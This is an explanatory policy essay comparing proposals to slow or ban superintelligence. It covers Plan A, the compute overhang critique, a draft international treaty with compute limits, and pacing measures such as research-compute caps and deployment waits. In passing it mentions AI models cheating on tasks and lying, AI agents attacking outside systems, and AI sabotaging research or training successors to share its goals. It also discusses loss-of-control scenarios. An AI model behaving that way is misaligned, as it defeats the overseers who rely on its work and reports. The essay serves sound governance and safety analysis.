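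Some readers doubt that control would work on millions of expert-level systems for years. The paper's answer is that if control fails before AI reaches that level, governments should pause at a lower level of capability. If alignment takes longer than the expected couple of years of expert-level AI work, the same scenario would unfold over more years.

The schedule leaves about five years between the second pause and superintelligence. That is several times as long as Amodei's extra year or two, but it may not be enough. Alignment took six and a half years in the earlier example, where AI could speed up only three-quarters of the work.

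Around 2040, once governments are confident that their AI is aligned, they hand it what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". Elected or appointed leaders still make policy, but if one of them tried to launch nuclear weapons during a coup, the AI in charge of the weapons would refuse. Governments hand this over because a treaty between people can collapse at any time. The plan avoids a permanent stop for the same reason, and because of the worry that covert projects would eventually catch up.

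Plan A therefore offers existential security only from the handover onward. Before then, it provides time and a safer way to use that time. The end state still depends on someone being able to tell that an AI is aligned, which is also the unsolved problem in the companies' plans.

### If there is no deal

The fallback is Plan B, in which the United States tries to slow China down without its consent. The president gathers a coalition of willing countries, declares that no rival will reach superintelligence first, and merges the leading American AI efforts into one project under presidential control.

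Plan B doesn't require a rival's agreement, but it has most of the dangers of a national project. It could provoke a war, and it gives the president enormous power. It also provides time only while the campaign against China works. Trying it too early could be a serious mistake, because the hostility it causes would make Plan A much harder to negotiate later. The AI Futures Project worked out Plan B in less detail than the main scenario and left its ending ambiguous.

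### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft of Plan A, thinks the plan could make a deal's collapse far more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying the fire. The plan's spare chips are an overhang, unused potential that lets progress jump once a restraint ends.

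The paper estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

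Whoever broke the deal could also use every published method that governments had banned, and by then many more countries and companies would have enough chips to try. A country that feared this might cheat first.

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips there are. If a tenth of the original year consists of experiments that can't be sped up, the explosion would take about five weeks even if everything else went 600 times as fast. Governments would have much longer than a single day to respond, but still very little time to save a treaty.

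Davidson says the added danger depends on what would happen without Plan A. If a race is 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster race can't be much worse. If the risk would have been 10%, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could raise it a lot.

Mutually Assured Compute Destruction is supposed to prevent all this, but Davidson doubts it would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and the cheating side could copy its new models elsewhere or send troops to defend its data centres before an attack came. The arrangement gets more complicated with more than two powers. For example, if only China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

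He worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, for example, and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

China would also end up further behind. In the scenario, it has a bit more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that the other can't reach, in the same proportions as before the deal. If only those chips survived, China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when neither side attacks, this arrangement depends on a government attacking even though it would lose most of its own economy.

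Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but governments would be trusting AI with an act of war to gain time to learn whether they can trust it, and a false alarm would be ruinous.

He would prefer to limit chips at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. This has drawbacks, since software advances leak to covert projects and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. His best argument is that governments could more easily reverse this choice. They could add data centres later if the software route looked too dangerous, but they would find it very hard to demolish data centres and factories that had become valuable.

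The authors accept much of this. Larsen thinks the build-out is a good idea only if rapid growth has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. *Additional research for Plan A* says that a version which limits compute would address Davidson's concern and be "more enforceable". Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A. He fears that it would leave China in a stronger position if the deal collapsed, but he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

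### Published methods and hidden improvements

Some readers think the more urgent danger is a breakthrough that lets superhuman AI run on few chips. If researchers can publish freely, one of them may discover and share such a method, and controlling large data centres would no longer matter. One critic wants criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, and wants American and Chinese officials posted in each other's laboratories.

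*Plan A* answers that governments would be slowing algorithmic research under the plan, and that bans on discussion would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, adds that drastic improvements that work with little compute seem to have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a method would have to be found only once.

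Secrecy wouldn't necessarily help with that case. Another reader pointed out that if officials from both countries watched each other's research, both governments would learn of the breakthrough, and each could use it in secret. A harder objection to publication is that developers have already released the weights of many models, and people could use newly published techniques to make those models more dangerous.

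The plan therefore relies on regulators to keep dangerous methods from being developed at all. It treats mandatory publication as a second safeguard, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they must give away. But the chance to publish may attract researchers, as it did at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that "the load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulation.

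A critic in the same discussion doubts that regulators could do it, and gives a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, though the usual benchmarks don't show this, and that the paper leaves out important details. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time officials raise this with India, companies in Europe and the United States have apparently copied the technique. A month later there are signs that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a technical score.

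Nobody in this story builds an obviously forbidden system, so better inspections wouldn't solve the problem. *What Plan A cannot verify* similarly argues that verification produces evidence, but people still have to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and then act on that decision.

The critic thinks regulation could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress. Even then, the ten years from 2030 to 2040 would bring five years' worth of new methods, on top of 10,000 times as much compute. AI assistants might make the regulators much more effective, and the critic admits to being unusually sceptical about that.

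### Restricting the supply of chips instead

A rival version, which its proponent calls "Plan A*", keeps much of Plan A but has governments mainly restrict chips. Researchers would be expected to keep finding better methods, but more slowly, because they need compute to test their ideas. The proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years "in many worlds". Another participant in the discussion ranks it among about five plans that can compete with the published Plan A.

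This version relies on officials to count and control physical objects, which they do better than judging research papers. It also avoids most of Davidson's overhang. But the estimate of 15 to 30 years depends on how much a shortage of chips slows the search for better methods. If those methods kept halving the compute needed for a given capability every year, a fixed stock of chips would be equivalent to one about 1,000 times larger after ten years and 33,000 times larger after 15. If the shortage meant each halving took three years, the gain after 15 years would be only 32-fold.

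The critic who told the story about India would go further and dismantle the supply chain. The parties would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the chip factories, the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the equipment for making those machines, and they would disperse the engineers. The critic estimates that if the deal later failed, rebuilding and catching up would take another 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate again.

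China's efforts to make the most advanced kind of lithography machine give some idea of how long rebuilding might take. Another reader notes that they began in about 2019. Reuters reported that engineers finished a prototype in 2025, and the government's target for working chips is 2028. China had help from former employees of the leading manufacturer, and the rest of the industry still existed.

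The AI Futures Project thinks dismantling the supply chain is plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but isn't sure. Its main worry is that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give a country little advantage while the world is full of data centres, would give it a large one if those data centres were destroyed. A secret project using those chips might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 while talks about restarting dragged on, and then be only a few years from automating AI research.

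The critic replies that hidden chips probably wear out after about five years, with no factories to make replacements. A covert project would also need to build robots, weapons or more chips to gain power from a clever model, and other countries would probably notice this construction and bomb it. These are good reasons to expect a covert project to fail, unless its AI could gain power without a visible industrial base.

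For its first decade or two, a deal like this would look much like a permanent moratorium. But its supporters still expect to build superintelligence, perhaps after a century in which the great powers become as friendly as France and Germany are today.

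## An international ban on superintelligence

Plan A would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Supporters of a ban want to forbid anyone from building it, with no set end date. Their best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The one-sentence statement, given in full in the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

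The signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered the statement.

### The case for not building it

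Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong explains that they mean everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. They think people would lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

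Their first reason is that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals people want it to have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, point out that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to produce material that developers tried to block, and models still cheat on tasks and lie despite training meant to stop this. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems are newer evidence of the same kind.

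The second reason is that one failure may be final. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and engineers can change the design, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake. Developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, with a system unlike any they had tested.

A careful developer can't remove the danger alone, either. If five projects each built a superintelligence with an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, the overall chance of extinction would be 41%, unless an early success stopped the others.

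A review in Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. This is a fair objection to near-certainty about extinction, but the case for a ban doesn't require near-certainty. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify one. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

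The weaker claim is much easier to defend. But a 10% risk justifies a ban only if trying to impose one leaves the world safer than the alternatives would.

### Tools in place of superintelligence

People might give up less under a ban than they expect. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). AI that is strong in all three could replace people altogether.

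AI is easier to manage if it lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A brilliant system that answers questions on any subject but can't act by itself lacks autonomy. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous and still be manageable if its abilities are modest. Aguirre calls AI that people can keep under control "Tool AI" and expects it to transform medicine, science and education.

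Aguirre would stop superintelligence with hard international caps on the compute used to train a system and the speed at which it runs. Human-level AI is harder to define, so he relies first on liability for it. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would pay for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers had been careful, and in some cases would face criminal charges. Systems that lacked one property would come under ordinary liability rules.

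Features built into the chips would help enforce the caps. A chip could stop working unless its licence was regularly renewed. It could also prove roughly where it was by responding to a signal from a monitoring station. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of the station.

One objection is that tools wouldn't bring the same benefits. Finding a new treatment takes more than predicting how a molecule behaves. Somebody has to choose a promising target, combine evidence from several fields, plan months of experiments and change the plan when one fails. An AI that did all this would need all three properties. If a person had to approve each step, the work could go no faster than that person.

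Aguirre replies that people can combine tools into sophisticated systems and still oversee them. *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the essay's website, promises "all of the benefits without the risks", which seems too strong. Tools should do well where people can state a problem precisely and check the answer, but less well where the hard part is deciding what to try. But for a ban to make sense, tools only need to bring enough benefits to make waiting worthwhile, and people could still have the rest later if the ban ended.

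The limit on autonomy is also easy to get around in practice, because a short program can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by carrying out its answers and prompting it for the next step. Governments would therefore probably have to limit capability as well, and a compute cap does this only for a while. Aguirre acknowledges that in image recognition the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need about a hundredth as much.

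### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by also restricting research. Their draft treaty has 15 articles, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

Under Article I, countries promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. Since nobody knows how close to superintelligence it is safe to get, the promise also covers work that brings it materially nearer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It also treats any unauthorised training beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

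Article III puts a council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto. A technical body does the daily work. Its director can change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Compute used | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
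| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

By 2025, some developers had already trained models with more compute than the main limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to allow for better methods, but people could keep using existing models, including those that exceeded it. An earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also centred on a compute limit. Governments would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

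Article V gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to bring it into a monitored site. Owners keep their chips. Governments update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster would be little use for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100.

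Article VI requires inspectors to track new chips from the factory to a registered site. Factories they can't monitor must stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty normally can't buy them. Under Article VII, inspectors check what registered chips are doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. They might also require slow connections between chips, which allow people to run a finished model but make training a large one impractical. Owners must switch off any chips inspectors can't check.

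Article VIII restricts research on better ways to train general AI, on training across scattered chips, and on faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could train a model in nine days that would take them two years now. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

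Under Article IX, each country creates an agency to explain these rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A few people working on a completely new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

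### Inspections and violations

Article X relies on national intelligence agencies, short-notice inspections, and whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If one member accuses another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

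If diplomacy and sanctions fail, Article XII allows a country to launch cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. The country must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and other members agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. Yudkowsky and Soares also want strict enforcement. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they say that some countries might not believe in the danger and might go ahead anyway.

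The rules for inspection have a serious gap. An inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could veto one of its own sites. But Article XII lets a country attack on credible evidence and has the council review the attack afterwards. If American intelligence suspected a hidden Chinese project and China blocked the inspection, the treaty would let the United States attack the site but not inspect it. A refusal would be suspicious, but it would be safer to have a right to inspect that neither country could veto.

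Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the treaty by consensus and holds a review every three years. The treaty has no end date. Article XV allows a country to leave with 12 months' notice, but the country must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. After it leaves, other countries may still attack any attempt it makes to build superintelligence.

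Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but that assumption now looks doubtful. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the shorter research tasks without help, and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would require more invasive monitoring and might become impossible.

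Small clusters would make a ban on research even harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A group could use a strong downloadable model for forbidden research without registering anything. It would need many more chips to test its ideas at scale, so the limits on training would still help.

### Four futures compared

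*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that governments should build an "off switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, even if they haven't agreed to use it. Barnett and Scher expect that governments will eventually need to use it for a long halt. They compare this path with an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and mutual threats of sabotage:

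| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher find only the halt acceptable. Under light regulation, companies would race each other, and rival states could steal their models. Mutual threats of sabotage might keep AI weak for a time, but the United States and China could still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, even if neither feared the other. They also consider an agreement, similar to Plan A, under which both countries slowly build more capable AI while monitoring each other. They reject it because nobody can reliably tell an aligned system from a misaligned one.

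The ranking depends heavily on two openly stated assumptions, that alignment is hard and that a halt is feasible. Amodei, who believes careful developers can make the risk very small, would reject the first. The second makes the comparison uneven, because the halt's low risk ratings assume that governments achieve it, while the national project's high ratings partly reflect the chance that it fails.

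Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a successful halt, 30% under mutual sabotage and 50% under light regulation. If an attempt at a halt has a 20% chance of success and otherwise leaves the world with light regulation, the total risk is 41%, which is worse than the 30% under mutual sabotage. The attempt would need more than about a 44% chance of success to carry less risk than mutual sabotage. But if a failed attempt led to mutual sabotage instead, the total risk would be 25%, and even a small chance of a halt would be worth pursuing.

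So the advice to build an off switch is easier to defend than the ranking. Knowing where the chips are would help governments carry out a halt or several of the alternatives, and they could build the capacity to track them without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

The low rating for the risk of war also looks optimistic. The draft treaty relies on the threat of force as a last resort, much as mutual sabotage does. Inspections and agreed limits should make an attack less likely, but only while the great powers cooperate. If one of them refused inspections, the halt could become the kind of standoff that Barnett and Scher rate as high-risk.

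### Three kinds of ban

People who call for a ban differ on how it should end. The most common proposal is a ban until somebody shows that superintelligence would be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence and Scher and colleagues both take this position, although the treaty Scher and colleagues propose has no end date. They suggest lifting the ban after alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. A closely monitored international project might then build superintelligence.

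Unlike a ten-year pause, which ends unless governments renew it, this ban continues unless they agree to lift it, so those who want it lifted have to make the case. The Statement also requires public support before the ban is lifted, so a technical solution wouldn't be enough. The draft treaty has no such requirement, and the United States and China could lift the ban by themselves while they were the council's only members.

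A second proposal is to ban superintelligence for decades while people improve human abilities, so that more capable researchers can work on alignment. Yudkowsky is its best-known advocate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the idea as a research question and mentions improving human intelligence and emulating human brains on computers. It says a halt might need to last "years, decades, or centuries". Improving human abilities would take a long time. If a method worked only on embryos, for example, the first people to benefit would need some 25 years to grow up and train as researchers.

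The third possibility is a permanent ban, which none of these proposals includes. The argument in Yudkowsky's book applies to present conditions and current techniques, which could change, though he can sound as if he wants a permanent ban. He called anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

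Aguirre offers the best argument for a permanent ban, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A few companies could take over most of the economy, and superintelligence would be a second intelligent species that decided humanity's future, however kindly it treated people. Anyone who opposes superintelligence mainly for that reason has no cause to lift the ban when alignment is solved. Aguirre would let humanity choose to build more powerful and independent systems once it had the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

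## Which measures slow AI, and by how much

A ban needs at least the United States and China to agree. A single company or government can slow AI without waiting for anybody.

For years, people who feared extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that this was a mistake. Grace counts three things as slowing. Overall progress can slow, for example because funding falls. People and money can move from riskier research to other work. Developers can also halt one kind of work until they are confident it is safe, which is a safety rule that delays AI as a side effect.

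Regulators already slow other valuable technologies. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is good evidence that caution can hold back a useful technology for decades, and that the delay can do terrible harm.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace adds that badly designed AI rules will often slow AI by accident, and thinks regulating too little is by far the greater danger. I expect the effect to depend on which work a rule slows. A rule that delayed hospital software but didn't affect research at the leading AI companies would have the drawbacks of slowing AI and few of the benefits.

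In 2026, "pacing" became the usual word for slowing AI. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what the word means, and that opponents therefore attack policies that supporters don't want.

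### What each measure acts on

| What the measure acts on | Example | Who can impose it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and training compute | Export controls, or a postponed training run | A government that controls part of the chip supply, a chip seller, or a company for its own runs |
| Compute spent on AI research | A cap on its share of a company's compute | A company for itself, or a government for companies in its territory |
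| Use of new models inside the company | A wait before a new model may help build the next | The same |
| Release | Selling a new model to a few selected partners first | The same |
| Money and legal risk | Less investment, or liability for harm | Investors, legislatures or courts |

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees the very specific supply chain for AI chips as a significant source of leverage. How much a chip shortage would slow AI depends on how far software can improve without more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, so a length that had doubled every four months would double every eight. But the model excludes the case many advocates of slowing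 fear most, because it assumes AI can't set off runaway improvement in its own software without extra compute.

Limits on release do the least to slow research. A company that holds back a model can still use it internally and can run experiments on the chips that would have served customers. Holding models back also reduces misuse and gives foreign rivals less to copy.

Liability works more slowly, by making companies pay for careless work. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone would give companies too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since they can't lose more than they own.

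The US government wouldn't need a treaty to slow down American AI companies. Lifland and colleagues think it could do so today with almost no preparation. The simplest rule would require the companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would temporarily stop them from improving their best models.

### Capping the compute that goes into research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less drastic rule, a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Their example, in rounded figures, moves most of that compute to customers:

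| Use of compute | Without the limit | With the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To show that it is within the limit, a company logs every job run on its chips. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts towards the limit. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

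Larsen and Dean admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic audit by doing research on compute the auditor doesn't know about, or by labeling capability research as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

Separating safety research from capability research is difficult, because a method that makes a model better at following instructions may make it both safer and more capable. Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this problem. Companies would spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the research was public instead of judging whether it was about safety. Companies would have little reason to pass off valuable capability research as safety research, because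 they would have to publish it.

The effect of a cap depends on how much research needs compute as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a company cut the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 15% and labour stayed the same, software would improve at about 52% of its former speed. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the cut could reduce labour too. If labour fell by the same proportion as compute, software would improve at about 23% of its former speed.

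Tadepalli uses the model to reinterpret METR's finding that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to buy them more compute. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. This favours compute caps, although Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives.

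A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. Once a company's total compute had grown a little more than fourfold, 15% of it would be as much compute as the 64% it used before. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests capping compute at a fixed amount instead, such as 10% of what companies were spending on it at the end of 2026.

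Another way to give safety research more compute is to take it from customers and leave capability research alone. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, yet both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

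If that is right, much of the benefit of a compute cap might come from the extra safety research and little from the delay. The result depends on safety compute producing useful knowledge in time, so it would be much less reassuring if alignment needs steps that more compute can't speed up.

### Making new models wait

Amodei's proposed speed limit applies to models rather than chips. A company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

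*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) shows how such a rule might work. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Before using one, they would send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For the next 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 in later years, they could use that checkpoint only for safety tests. They could keep training it during that time, because a rule that stopped training would encourage them to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model.

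Other versions are much stricter. Lifland and colleagues would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Westover suggests either a six-month wait or a freeze that would permanently bar companies from using models made after January 2026 for AI research. The permitted models would keep improving under a wait but not under a freeze.

A wait also gives people time to find problems before a model influences its successor. Lifland and colleagues point out that the wait delays when AI could sabotage research or train the next model to share its own goals.

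A company could get around the rule by having its own public model, or a competitor's, do the research outside and then bringing the results in. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would need to account for all of a company's compute to enforce a wait, just as they would for a cap.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, rates compute caps as similar to deployment lags or slightly better, and describes combining them as ideal. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more of its effect later. The preference for caps is weak enough that, if only one is adopted, it should be the more politically feasible one.

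### Permission tied to a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Under a rule based on safety cases, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

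In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes AI behave in ways that are hard to predict.

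Amodei favours a related rule that would block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This fits his view that the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains and inspects a model. The rule would stop careless companies but let those with good evidence of safety continue, whereas a compute cap slows both equally.

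The AI Futures Project accepted much of this in August. Lifland and colleagues thought the ideal system would limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating it. The limit could be, for example, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which would still allow about 11% a year. Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit would give a company a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient.

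Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and they might well approve dangerous models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports support this worry, since METR agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate.

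A perfect test for harm wouldn't be enough either, because a company could discover dangerous methods and have them stolen before it used any dangerous model. Westover compares waiting for a safety case to fail to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Rivals may also doubt a company's promise to stop later, but slowing down now, to its own disadvantage, shows that it is serious.

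I find the first objection much stronger than the others. Amodei would cover training as well as use, so his version could stop a company earlier, and a threshold could be low enough to leave time to slow down. But with thresholds, somebody still has to judge whether safety has kept up. With a cap or a wait, auditors need only count chip-hours or days. However, a company could use its whole allowance on the most dangerous research.

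OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that require less judgement about capability. Companies would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable in that later stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse,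 and so look weaker than it was. All three researchers would still accept such a limit as one part of a larger set of rules.

### The estimated delays

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposed wait and of the steps Anthropic took in November. The estimate for a compute cap is Larsen and Dean's:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
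| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
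| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, though Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Larsen and Dean call their figure rough.

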